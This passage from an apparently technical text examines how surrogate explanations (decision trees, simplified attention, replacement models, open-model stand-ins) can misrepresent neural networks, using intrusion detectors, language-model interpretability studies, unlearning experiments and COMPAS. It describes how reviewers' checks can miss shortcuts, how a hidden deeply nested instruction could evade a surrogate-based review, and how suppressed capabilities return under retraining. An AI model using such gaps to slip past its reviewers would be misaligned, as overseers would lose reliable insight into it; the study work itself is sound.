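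To test whether the detector did the same, the researchers replaced the three bytes in the VPN samples with values typical of ordinary traffic. The tree would now label every VPN sample as ordinary, but the detector's scores did not change. If its average recall of 0.956 weights the two classes equally, it still recognized at least 91% of the altered VPN samples. The tree and the detector therefore agreed on at most 9% of those samples, although the tree's fidelity on the original test data was perfect.

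The researchers then altered longer stretches of bytes. The detector's F1 fell to 0.856 when they changed bytes 32 to 63, to 0.734 when they changed the first 64 bytes, and to 0.398 when they changed the first 128, with recall close to that of a coin toss. The tree misidentified the particular bytes but correctly showed that the detector depended heavily on the start of the file. The result for the longest alteration is harder to interpret, because changing bytes past the headers creates samples unlike any real traffic, which could cause errors even in a sound detector.

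### A Heartbleed attack that the tree would have caught

Heartbleed is an attack on a flaw in encryption software. The attacker sends a short message but overstates its length, and the server replies with enough of its own memory to fill the stated length. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest, which classifies by a vote among many decision trees, to recognize Heartbleed and 12 other attacks in the widely used CIC-IDS-2017 dataset.

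The extracted tree first checks the size of the largest packet that the server sends back, and labels the flow as Heartbleed if it is above about 12,000 bytes. This rule is reasonable because the stolen memory leaves the server in a large reply. When the researchers removed this measurement from the data, the next most important one was the total time between the server's packets, which also separated Heartbleed almost perfectly. These times were very long because the recorded attacker had never closed the connection between messages.

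Closing the connection is easy, so the researchers generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks in which the attacker closed it after receiving the stolen data. The replies were about as large as before, but the total times were much shorter. The forest recognized none of the new attacks.

Jacobs and colleagues do not report running the tree on these attacks. If the replies stayed above 12,000 bytes, as the unchanged packet sizes suggest, the tree would have detected all the attacks. A reviewer who approved the rule about large replies would have approved a sensible rule that the forest did not follow. The researchers found the fault because they looked beyond the first tree and knew how the attack works.

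### Packet counters and campus traffic

nPrintML takes the individual bits of packet headers as its input, 4,480 of them from the first five packets of a flow. A bit that is absent, for example because the flow has fewer than five packets, has the value −1. The extracted tree relied on a counter called time-to-live, which the sender of a packet sets and each router on the way reduces by one. In CIC-IDS-2017, the attacks came from outside the site and the harmless traffic from inside. Most attacks also came from a Linux computer that starts the counter at 64, while one flood of traffic came from a Windows computer that starts it at 128. A detector can therefore recognize the attacks by where their packets came from.

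The researchers removed the counter and other prominent bits and retrained the model several times. With only one header field left, it still reached an F1 of 0.990. This shows that the recording contains many shortcuts, but it is evidence about the retrained models, not the original.

The researchers tested the original model, nPrintML, on 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, using alerts from Suricata, a rule-based detector, as labels. nPrintML identified none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows, and its F1 was 0.13 for port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for open services. The extracted tree helps explain the low port-scan score. It identifies port scans by checking whether the second packet is missing, and most scans in the training data had just one packet. On the campus, most scanners sent a second packet to avoid triggering the target's defenses.

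The denial-of-service result confirms that the detector fails on this traffic, but it doesn't confirm that the time-to-live counter is the reason. The campus differs from the original site in many ways, and Suricata's alerts are not always correct. The Heartbleed test supports a clearer explanation because the researchers changed one thing about the attack.

Jacobs and colleagues chose models whose code and data were public, and they warn that the results do not represent the field. They found a fault or signs of one in all seven models, so the study does not show how often Trustee would raise suspicion about a sound detector. A tree with very few questions can also mean that the task is easy.

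### Finding faults and ruling them out

One failure proves that a detector has a fault, but a detector that passes every test could still fail on an input that nobody has tried. Jacobs and colleagues themselves acknowledge that although finding a shortcut shows that a model cannot be trusted, finding none does not show that it can be.

Replay, or running the detector on inputs where the tree appears to fail, also cannot reveal faults that the tree does not share. Even if the detector handled 10,000 such inputs correctly, reviewers would have no evidence about the new Heartbleed attacks, which they would not have replayed because the tree's rule looked sound there.

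A review can have four outcomes.

| Outcome | What follows for the detector | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the tree, confirmed by replay | It fails on the inputs replayed | Why it fails, and how often it will fail in use |
| Fault in the tree, not confirmed | It handles the inputs replayed | Whether it fails on similar inputs |
| No fault in the tree, agreement measured on ordinary traffic | It breaks the rule on at most the disagreement rate in that traffic | Its behavior on rare or new traffic |
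| No fault in the tree, agreement measured on shifted traffic | The same limit applies to the shifted traffic | Its behavior under any other change |

A confirmed fault is real regardless of the tree's fidelity. To estimate how much harm it will do, reviewers also need to know how common the failing inputs are. For Heartbleed, that means knowing how many attackers close the connection.

If replay does not confirm a fault, the tree is unreliable near those inputs. In toy Pong, running the network from the tree's losing state settled whether the network had the fault in that state. In the VPN case, reviewers who stopped after the three-byte test would have wrongly cleared a detector that depended on other header bytes. Reviewers should therefore vary the test before ruling out a fault, and recheck other claims based on the same part of the tree.

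Recent experiments show why a test of one feature can miss a detector's dependence on others. *DeepWeave* (2026) introduces a detector that combines a neural network with logical rules. In one test, the researchers removed the features listed in an explanation and measured how much of the original decision's probability remained. Removing the feature ranked highest by either of two standard explanation methods left about 90%, and removing the top ten left 65% to 77%. Removing the conditions listed in DeepWeave's own explanations, an average of 2.4, left 11%.

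A copy can also exaggerate a fault. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, planted a misleading feature in a year of real encrypted traffic and trained large classifiers and copies about a hundredth of their size. The small models relied on the feature about twice as much as the large ones when it did not perfectly predict the label. Abbasi attributes this to their size, because it happened whether or not they had learned from a large model. The copies were small neural networks, and decision trees might behave differently. Still, a shortcut that looks dominant in a small copy may matter less in the detector, and replay can test whether it does.

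When the tree shows no fault, the conclusion that the detector has none either depends on how often the two agree. As with the warehouse robot's close-range states, the detector could miss every instance of an attack that is rarer than its disagreements with the tree.

Measuring agreement on shifted traffic can show that this danger is real, as the drop from 100% to at most 9% did for the altered VPN samples. A good score is reassuring only about changes similar to the one tested. Attackers look for changes that defeat the detector, so a defender cannot assume that future attacks will resemble the tested shift.

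Other kinds of explanation can also be incomplete. In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) explain models for computer networks through a list of concepts that engineers use, and report fidelity of 93% to 99% across three applications, including the detection of denial-of-service attacks. In *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst object that the method assumes the list is complete and offers no way to check. An explanation can therefore seem plausible while omitting something the model uses.

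### What pruning removes

Trustee's pruning keeps the branches that classify the most flows. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the smallest branches often reflect quirks of the training data, and that a few large ones are usually enough to reveal a shortcut. This pruning suits a search for shortcuts that affect most decisions, but a safety reviewer may care more about the exceptions handled by the small branches it removes.

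Suppose a hospital's detector classifies a million flows a day, and an unpruned tree with 400 branches agrees with it on 99.5% of them. A large branch raises an alarm for connections from outside the hospital on unusual ports. A small branch makes an exception for maintenance sessions with infusion pumps and labels them harmless whatever they contain. The detector makes the same exception. These sessions make up 1,000 flows a day, or 0.1% of traffic.

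A security engineer who saw the small branch would probably object, since an attacker could use the maintenance port to reach the pumps, and could confirm the fault by replaying an attack on that port. But if pruning cuts the branch and its flows fall under the general rule, the tree raises an alarm for every pump session. Overall agreement drops only from 99.5% to 99.4%, while agreement on pump sessions drops from 100% to zero. The reviewers would then approve the claim that the detector raises an alarm for these connections, and nothing in the pruned tree would prompt them to test it.

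Heartbleed could have disappeared in the same way. The quarter of CIC-IDS-2017 that the researchers set aside for testing contained 3 Heartbleed flows and 680,000 from one flood attack. A Heartbleed branch would be among the smallest if branches were ranked by raw counts. It appears at the top of the pruned tree because the researchers balanced the training data by repeating the rare attacks, which raised Heartbleed to about 7% of the flows. Balancing helps only when the rare cases have their own label. The pump sessions would be labeled "harmless" like most other traffic, so they would remain a tiny share of their class.

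Jacobs and colleagues suggest that a user who wants to see more branches can request a larger number and run Trustee again. They acknowledge that the new run will usually prune a different tree because the sampling is random, so the missing branch may not appear. Reviewers can avoid this by keeping the unpruned tree. A program can search all 899 nodes of the Heartbleed tree for branches that label traffic to critical machines as harmless. Reviewers can then read those branches, however small, and replay flows from each one. They can also ask for a separate agreement rate for each kind of traffic that matters to them.

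Pruned summaries are still in use. *UNAD+* (2026), an attack detector that includes a random forest, comes with decision trees that its designers say "capture the dominant decision rules" of the forest. Such a summary helps explain ordinary decisions, but by design it leaves out exceptions like the one for the pumps.

### Trustee on an anomaly detector, and rules that replace it

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *IDSForge*, tested Trustee under harder conditions. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce harmless flows and raises an alarm when it reproduces a flow badly. They gave Trustee only harmless flows and the detector's decisions on them, then measured how often the extracted tree agreed with the detector on traffic that included attacks. Agreement was between 47% and 60% on three datasets. SCD-Tree, which describes the detector by ranges of values,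 reached 93% to 95% under the same restriction. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single tree was too coarse to approximate the autoencoder.

Those scores may partly reflect the surrogates' mistakes about attacks as well as their disagreements with the autoencoder. On CIC-IDS-2017, the published detection rates and mix of traffic imply that the tree was correct on 50.6% of flows, almost the same as its reported 50.7% agreement with the autoencoder. For SCD-Tree the two figures are also nearly equal, at about 95%. Such a close match for two very different surrogates implies that the autoencoder was right on nearly every flow, which would be surprising because the best earlier detector trained only on harmless traffic reached an F1 of 94% on this dataset.

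Fu and colleagues propose deploying readable rules instead of a network, as the powertrain engineers do when they install the table they review. Their network learns ranges of values that describe harmless traffic, and a program converts these into rules for Suricata. Any flow that matches no rule raises an alarm, and the conditions it violates show why.

There are 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS-2017. An engineer can read any one of them but would need a program to check them all. The rules also scored 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points lower in Suricata than in offline tests, because Suricata computes each flow's measurements as packets arrive, and small differences in those measurements can change the rules' output.

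Readable rules can still contain shortcuts. IDSForge's offline F1 of 99.65% comes from CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset in which Jacobs and colleagues found attacks that a detector could recognize by the computer that sent them. IDSForge uses only eight measurements of timing, size and connections, which excludes some of those shortcuts, but the timing measurements could still capture the long silences in the Heartbleed recording. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) looks for such shortcuts in the data itself, before anyone reads a tree or a rule. For example, IP addresses may predict the label well at a site where they never change but become useless where they do.

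## Simplified language models tested on unfamiliar inputs

In the VPN case, a tree that matched its detector on every recorded test session agreed with it on at most 9% of the altered ones. Researchers who study language models have made this kind of comparison more systematically. They simplify part of a network to make it readable, run the simplified version as a surrogate, and count how often its output matches the original's, first on familiar inputs and then on deliberately changed ones. Nobody approves or deploys anything in these studies, and the surrogates are not decision trees. But many transfers of approval rest on the assumption that a surrogate that matches a network on familiar inputs will also match it on unfamiliar ones, and these studies test that assumption directly.

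### Matching brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 200,000 sequences of brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network must find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}". To make the test demanding, the researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions from the matching opening bracket.

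A transformer finds the right opening bracket through attention, which lets each position draw information from earlier ones. Each position has a query and a key, both lists of 32 numbers in these networks. The attention that position i gives to position j is proportional to

exp(q · k),

where q is the query at i, k is the key at j, and q · k multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The networks have two layers, and their solution resembles an algorithm that people had already written for the task. The first layer works out how deeply each position is nested. The second attends to the latest opening bracket at the matching depth.

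Friedman and colleagues simplified attention in the second layer in three ways and left the rest of the network alone.

- Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which keys and queries vary most, using a sample of 1,000 training sequences. The surrogate keeps the first few directions and discards the rest.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries from the same sample into groups. The surrogate then replaces each key or query with the center of the nearest group.
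- One-hot attention gives all of a position's attention to the single earlier position with the highest score. It uses no sample.

They then compared each surrogate with the original on several sets of 20,000 sequences.

| Test sequences | Original network | Surrogates with reduced or clustered keys and queries | Surrogate with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting patterns seen in training, with different bracket types | Perfect accuracy | Close match; nearly 100% the same predictions with only four dimensions | Close match |
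| Unseen nesting patterns | Almost perfect accuracy | Clearly worse match | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% accuracy | Clearly worse match | Worse match, but slightly more accurate than the original |

On unseen patterns, the four-dimensional surrogate's predictions often differed from the network's, although the network still did well. A reviewer who saw only the first row could miss this and conclude that four dimensions are enough to describe what the network does.

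The first row is an easier test than it sounds. Its sequences are at most 30 symbols long, much shorter than most of the training data. Longer sequences almost never repeat a pattern, because the number of possible patterns grows so fast with length (16 pairs of brackets can nest in about 35 million ways, ignoring the depth limit). When Friedman and colleagues drew a fresh sample from the training distribution, nearly all of it had unseen patterns, and the results were almost identical to those for long sequences with unseen patterns. An ordinary random test sample would therefore have exposed this gap. Only the sequences with deeper nesting are outside the training distribution.

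When the simplified models make mistakes, they tend to attend to a bracket whose depth is off by an even number of levels. This is because the strongest signals in the keys and queries include whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and the simplified models keep this signal but lose some of the finer distinctions between depths. Short sequences contain few such brackets, which may be why the simplified models do so well on them.

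### Errors in both directions

The surrogate with reduced keys and queries underestimated the network's performance. A version with eight dimensions did badly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Using one-hot attention instead led to overestimates. In deep sequences, the original sometimes attends most to the correct bracket but gives enough attention to others that its prediction is wrong. One-hot attention ignores the other brackets and so avoids some of these mistakes. As with Zhou's rules that outperform their network, this improvement makes the surrogate a worse guide to how the original behaves.

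The more obvious danger for an approver is that the surrogate performs better than the deployed network. Suppose the warehouse robot accepts typed instructions with conditions nested inside conditions, and reviewers study a surrogate that interprets them correctly at every depth. They approve the claim that the robot follows instructions nested to any depth, but the deployed network gets a quarter of the deepest ones wrong.

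A pessimistic surrogate can lead reviewers to approve an unsafe network, as well as to reject a good one, because some safety claims rest on what a system cannot do. For example, if the surrogate fails to interpret anything nested more than ten deep, the reviewers may approve the claim that an instruction hidden at that depth has no effect. An attacker can then use such an instruction if the original network can still interpret it.

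Because the errors occur in both directions, reviewers cannot correct for them with a one-sided safety margin. The errors can also cancel out, so the two models perform equally well on average but fail on different inputs.

As with shifted traffic, a good score is evidence only about the kind of change tested. For example, the simplified model with one-hot attention would have passed a test on unseen patterns but failed one on deeper nesting.

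### Predicting computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a more practical task, predicting the next character in a computer program. They trained larger transformers, with four layers and four attention heads (separate attention mechanisms) in each, on about 200,000 Java functions whose brackets nest at most three deep. They tested the models on new Java functions, Java functions with deeper nesting, and functions written in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They used singular value decomposition to simplify one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model had predicted correctly.

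Agreement was higher on Java than on the unseen languages, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification. Deeper nesting in Java had no clear effect on agreement. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text gives other clues to which bracket comes next, so an exact match in depth matters less.

The size of the gap also depends on what the network has to predict. The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords such as "return", perhaps because the last few characters are often enough to predict them. It was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head from 64 dimensions to 16 left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in an unseen language. That head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. It seems to rely more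 on the discarded dimensions when the language is unfamiliar.

Reviewers should therefore ask how often the surrogate agrees with the original network on each kind of decision, as they should for each kind of network traffic. They also need to know how well the surrogate reproduces the original's mistakes, because that is where an approver most needs an accurate copy. Friedman and colleagues found that agreement was lower overall on characters the original had predicted wrongly than on those it had predicted correctly.

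In a further experiment, the gap between the original and simplified models depended on how the test inputs differed from the training data. The task was to translate commands such as "turn thrice" into a series of actions. When the test commands used a verb that had appeared only on its own in training, the original was right about 99% of the time, and simplifying it produced no noticeable gap. On sequences longer than any in training, the original was right about 60% of the time, and the gap was small but consistent.

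Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. The surrogate may miss features that were absent from the sample used to fit it, in which case adding unfamiliar inputs should help. Or the sample may contain a feature that explains so little of the variation that the simplification discards it, even though the network depends on it in harder cases. More data would not necessarily fix this. Both explanations could apply to a decision tree, which splits first on distinctions that matter in many of the recorded states.

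The networks in this study are small, and each surrogate simplifies only one component of one network. The researchers suggest that simplifying several connected components at once might produce larger gaps.

### Replacement models

Researchers at Anthropic have since built surrogates that replace much more of a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the blocks of artificial neurons between a transformer's attention layers. These blocks are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers train substitutes made of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. People can label many of these features, for instance as responding to the word "digital" or promoting numbers that end in 5. The replacement model keeps the original's attention layers and uses features in place of neurons.

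The largest set of substitutes for a small, 18-layer research model has 10 million features. It predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy predictions, where agreement would probably be higher. It also excludes the original's mistakes, and Friedman and colleagues' results suggest agreement would be lower on those.

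Part of the mismatch arises for the same reason that trees trained only on a network's own states drive poorly. Ameisen and colleagues train the features on activity recorded inside the original model, but when the replacement model runs, each layer receives the outputs of earlier substitutes, including their errors. Mistakes then build up from layer to layer, much as a controller's do from step to step.

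To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They record the original's attention on that prompt and hold it fixed, along with the factors that the network uses to rescale its internal values. Then, at each layer, they add an error term equal to the difference between what the original computed and what the features computed. The local model now matches the original exactly on that prompt. In simplified form, if N is the original, S is the surrogate and p is the prompt, the corrected surrogate is

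L(x) = S(x) + [N(p) − S(p)].

When x is p, L(x) equals N(p) whatever S is. Even a useless surrogate would score 100% on p after this correction, so the match is not evidence that the features describe the network well. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

Researchers look for evidence by intervening in the original network. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59, some features represent a number ending in 6 and others a number ending in 9. Reversing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the network had computed the last digit from 9 + 9. Reversing the features for numbers ending in 9 should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the answer was 91. The features correspond to a part of the network that matters for the last digit,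 but they did not predict every effect of changing it.

In a broader test, the researchers switched off individual features and measured the effect on later ones. The surrogate's predicted ranking of these effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers also made the same small changes inside the local model and the original. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The differences between the responses grew over the following layers, especially in size.

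Larger sets of features matched the original network's next token more often but did somewhat worse on this last test. A team that chose a surrogate by output agreement alone might therefore pick one that responds less like the network when something changes.

Ameisen and colleagues also warn that a surrogate with zero error on the training data could still compute a different function on other inputs. In one of their examples, Claude refused a request, written with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, for password-stealing software. When the researchers tried to trace why, nearly everything they found on the scrambled words was error terms, so the surrogate could not explain the refusal.

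A replacement model has an advantage over a decision tree here, because large error terms show that the model does not describe the network on that input. A tree assigns an action to every state, however unfamiliar, without indicating whether it still describes the network. But the researchers could compute the error terms only by running the original network on the scrambled request.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on evidence

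Outside researchers cannot look inside most commercial language models, so they often study an open model and hope that their findings apply to the closed one. The open model serves as a surrogate, although nobody trained it to imitate the closed model. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test uses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

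They start from each model's log-odds, a measure of how strongly it favors one answer:

log-odds = log P(true) − log P(false).

Prediction fidelity is the r², or proportion of shared variation, between two models' log-odds across all the questions. Unlike an agreement rate, it reflects confidence as well as the answer. To measure attribution fidelity, the researchers deleted one sentence or word at a time, recorded how much each model's log-odds changed, and calculated r² between those changes. Mechanistic fidelity compares the models' internal activity, so they could measure it only between open models. Cross-level fidelity is how well the surrogate's internal activity predicts the other model's attributions.

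The table gives the median over pairs of models.

| What the researchers compared | Deleting sentences | Deleting words |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions (log-odds) | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attributions (change in log-odds after a deletion) | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Mechanism: average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Mechanism: size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Mechanism: how far that change points towards one answer | 0.201 | 0.019 |
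| Cross-level: surrogate's attention and target's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The open models attended to almost the same parts of the text, but one model's attention was practically no help in predicting which sentences affected another model's answer. Deleting a sentence caused internal changes of similar size in different models, but these changes often pushed the answers in different directions. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models that agree on predictions or mechanisms don't necessarily agree on attributions.

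The gap between predictions and attributions comes partly from pooling all the questions. Capable models usually give high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones, and those two clusters alone produce a strong correlation. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", r² was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among those whose answer is "false", it was 0.407 and 0.429. On questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed much better than predictions, with an r² of 0.559 against 0.214 for "true" and 0.508 against 0.197 for "false". However, that restriction leaves less variation in the predictions, which tends to lower their r². The results show that a reviewer cannot infer one kind of agreement from the other, but not that models always agree more on answers than on evidence.

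The distinction matters because many approved claims are about what happens when an input changes. For example, "The answer does not depend on the last sentence" is a claim about attributions, and checking that the two models give the same answers on complete passages does not test it. Altering the VPN traffic similarly tested the effect of changing an input.

Averages also hide large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, as a surrogate to identify the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for random choice and 63% for counting shared words. On the other two-thirds, Qwen was right 47% of the time. For this pair of models and the eleven others they tried, the surrogate's confidence did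 not help identify the questions on which it was reliable.

These tests cover multiple-choice questions, not free text, and deleting a sentence can create a passage unlike anything a user would write. They also require the provider to disclose probabilities for each answer. The providers of the GPT-5 and Claude models disclose none, so the researchers left those models out. A team that has a surrogate and its own network does not face this restriction. It can make the same edit to the inputs of both and compare how their outputs change.

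### Matching outputs with different hidden capabilities

Two networks can give practically the same outputs and still differ in how easily they acquire an unwanted skill. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a study of unlearning, the attempt to remove a capability from a trained model. Existing methods tend only to suppress the capability, so a little further training brings it back.

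The researchers trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text. They then trained another model of the same design on English alone. Since this model had never learned Korean, it served as the ideal result of unlearning the language. Next they trained two student models to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text. One student started from the bilingual model and the other from random parameters.

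Both students learned to match the English-only model almost perfectly. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and measured how fast they improved. The student that started as the bilingual model learned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random parameters learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. An experiment with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the skills to remove, showed the same pattern.

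A reviewer comparing the two students' outputs would have found almost no difference between them, though one still had most of what it needed for Korean. The fidelity score didn't show this difference because it compares the models' outputs, not how they respond to training.

Lee and colleagues suppressed an unwanted skill in a model with a standard unlearning technique, then trained a randomly initialized student on the suppressed model's outputs. The student learned the desired behavior and, when retrained, was much slower than its teacher to regain the skill. If reviewers approve such a student because it resists retraining, but then deploy its teacher, the deployed network will lack that resistance. In this case, the sensible choice is to deploy the student.

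Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting it from a damaged copy of the suppressed model. The student's starting parameters are

(1 − α) × suppressed parameters + α × β × random noise,

where α controls how much of the old network is lost and β scales the noise. With α at 0, the student starts as the suppressed model itself, and with both α and β at 1 it starts from scratch. Larger values of α made the skill harder to recover but required more training to restore the desired behavior. At the strongest setting, the students were about as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

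The method's advantage was less clear when used to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. It again slowed relearning, but the resulting model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training did.

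### What carries over to controllers

These results are a good reason to check a controller's tree on unfamiliar states, but they do not show how large the gap will be. It could be larger for a decision tree, which replaces the whole network, than for Friedman and colleagues' surrogates, which keep nearly all of it. It could also be smaller, because a pole-balancing controller has only a few inputs, and a tree may cover that small space more thoroughly than four dimensions cover a language model's keys.

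The bracket and code tests also give the network and the surrogate the true sequence so far at each step, so a wrong prediction never affects the next input. The tests therefore do not measure how far two controllers would diverge over a whole closed-loop run.

The unlearning result applies mainly to controllers whose training continues after approval. If the network stays fixed, a hidden capability can affect its actions only on inputs that trigger it. If engineers retrain the network for a new warehouse, it may change quickly in ways they would not expect from the approved tree, so they would have to extract a new tree and repeat the review.

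The game, pole-balancing and powertrain studies described earlier do not report agreement between tree and network separately for familiar and shifted states. For instance, Laflamme and colleagues ran their trees on ten other driving cycles, but compared the trees' performance with the networks', not the gears they chose. A pole-balancing experiment modelled on the bracket study could measure agreement for each kind of state.

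1. Train several networks on poles between 40 and 60 centimetres long. Check that they can also balance somewhat longer poles, since otherwise the experiment cannot reveal a tree that underestimates its network.
2. Extract trees of several sizes, using only states that the networks visit with poles of the original lengths.
3. Let each network balance new poles of familiar length, then longer poles, then poles that receive harder pushes. Record how often the tree would have chosen the same action, separately for each condition.
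4. Run the tree and the network from the same starting positions, with the same pushes. Count the runs in which only the tree drops the pole and those in which only the network does.
5. Change one input at a time, such as the angle of the pole, and compare how each model's action changes.
6. Add some of the shifted states to the trees' training data and repeat the comparison on new ones.

In step 3, the experimenters should compare the two models on one randomly chosen state from each run, since states within a run are not independent. With about 300 runs per condition, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop in agreement from 99% to 95%. Step 6 helps distinguish between Friedman and colleagues' two explanations. If the gap closes, the original training data lacked the states that the tree needed. If it closes only for the larger trees, the small ones had too few branches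 to represent what the network does in those states, and a reviewer would have to choose between a tree that is easy to read and one that matches the network when conditions change.

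## Recidivism scores and explanations that use different inputs

Reviewers who read a surrogate may approve claims about both the model's outputs and its reasons. They may accept that it labels at most a fifth of defendants high risk, and also that it ignores a defendant's address, meaning that the label would stay the same if only the address changed. A high fidelity score can support the claim about outputs without testing the claim about reasons.

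### Two inputs that always match

In an invented example, a court uses a neural network to label defendants before trial. The network receives two numbers for each defendant. One, h, measures criminal history, and the other, p, measures poverty in the defendant's neighborhood. The designers scale both so that half of all defendants lie above zero and half below. The court forbids the use of p. In the county's records, h and p happen to be equal for every defendant. The network has learned to use p, while the surrogate uses h:

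- network: high risk if p ≥ 0
- surrogate: high risk if h ≥ 0

The two models agree on every defendant, so fidelity is 100%. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) uses an example of this form to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead people about which inputs a model uses.

A reviewer who approves the surrogate because it ignores poverty has not learned whether the network ignores it too. A network that used only h would have produced the same outputs and fidelity score, so the reviewer cannot use the score to distinguish a permitted network from a forbidden one. More records from the same county would not help, and neither would replay, because the surrogate never breaks the rule.

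Suppose the court then uses the network in another county, where h and p are independent and each is still equally likely to fall above or below zero. The four combinations of signs are equally common, and the models disagree in two of them, so they disagree half the time. If h and p instead follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the disagreement rate is arccos(r) / π.

| Correlation between h and p | Share of defendants on whom the models disagree |
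|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50% |

A surrogate that swaps one input for another needs a correlation of about 0.9995 between the two to reach 99% fidelity, which is rare in real records. But a surrogate can combine several permitted inputs, such as rent, employment and postal code, which together may reproduce a forbidden input much better than any one of them does.

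The reviewer can test the network directly by changing p from 1 to −1 for a defendant whose h is 1. The network's label changes from high risk to low risk, which is enough to disprove the claim that it ignores poverty, while the surrogate's label stays the same. As with the altered VPN traffic and the deleted sentences in the language-model tests, the useful comparison is between the two models' responses to a change.

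In the first county, some findings about the surrogate also apply to the network. Both models label as high risk everyone from the poorer half of neighborhoods and nobody else. A reviewer could object to that result after reading either model.

### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that courts and other agencies in the United States use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its developer, Northpointe, now called Equivant, keeps the calculation secret. Outsiders have had to study COMPAS by fitting their own models to its outputs, as is also done with neural networks, although COMPAS is not one.

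In 2016, the news organization ProPublica published an investigation that accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials use them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. For 6,172 defendants, the reporters fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a medium or high label by adding up contributions from each input:

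log-odds = −1.526 + 0.477 if black + 1.308 if under 25 − 1.356 if over 45 + 0.269 × number of prior offenses + other terms.

The other terms cover sex, other racial groups, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. This regression is a surrogate for COMPAS. The published results include its coefficients and a measure of overall fit, but not how often its label matched the one from COMPAS.

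ProPublica concluded from the coefficient of 0.477 that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after controlling for the other factors. The baseline for this figure is a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offenses and does not reoffend. The formula gives him a 17.9% chance of a medium or high label, and it gives an otherwise identical black man a 25.9% chance, which is 45% higher. If both men have five prior offenses, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, and the black man's is 26% higher.

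In the main article, ProPublica wrote that its test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and gender. ProPublica also reported that none of the 137 questions behind the COMPAS scores is about race, and Equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* likewise states that race is not part of the assessment. If race affects the score, it must do so through answers that differ between racial groups.

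ProPublica's best-known finding uses COMPAS's own scores, so it does not depend on the regression or any other surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labeled 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%) medium or high risk. These counts are still open to other objections. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in the data files that ProPublica built for its two-year comparisons.

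### How age can look like race

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) dispute what ProPublica inferred from the regression in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They repeated the regression on slightly different data and also found a large, statistically significant coefficient for race. They object that such a coefficient describes the fitted model, and that a different model that is almost as accurate may not need race.

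They began with age, which has a strong effect on the score. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum. Age and age at first arrest lower the total, while a history of violence, a history of noncompliance and problems with work or education raise it. If the formula were exact, people with no record and a first arrest at their current age would have the lowest scores for that age, and those scores would form a straight line when plotted against age.

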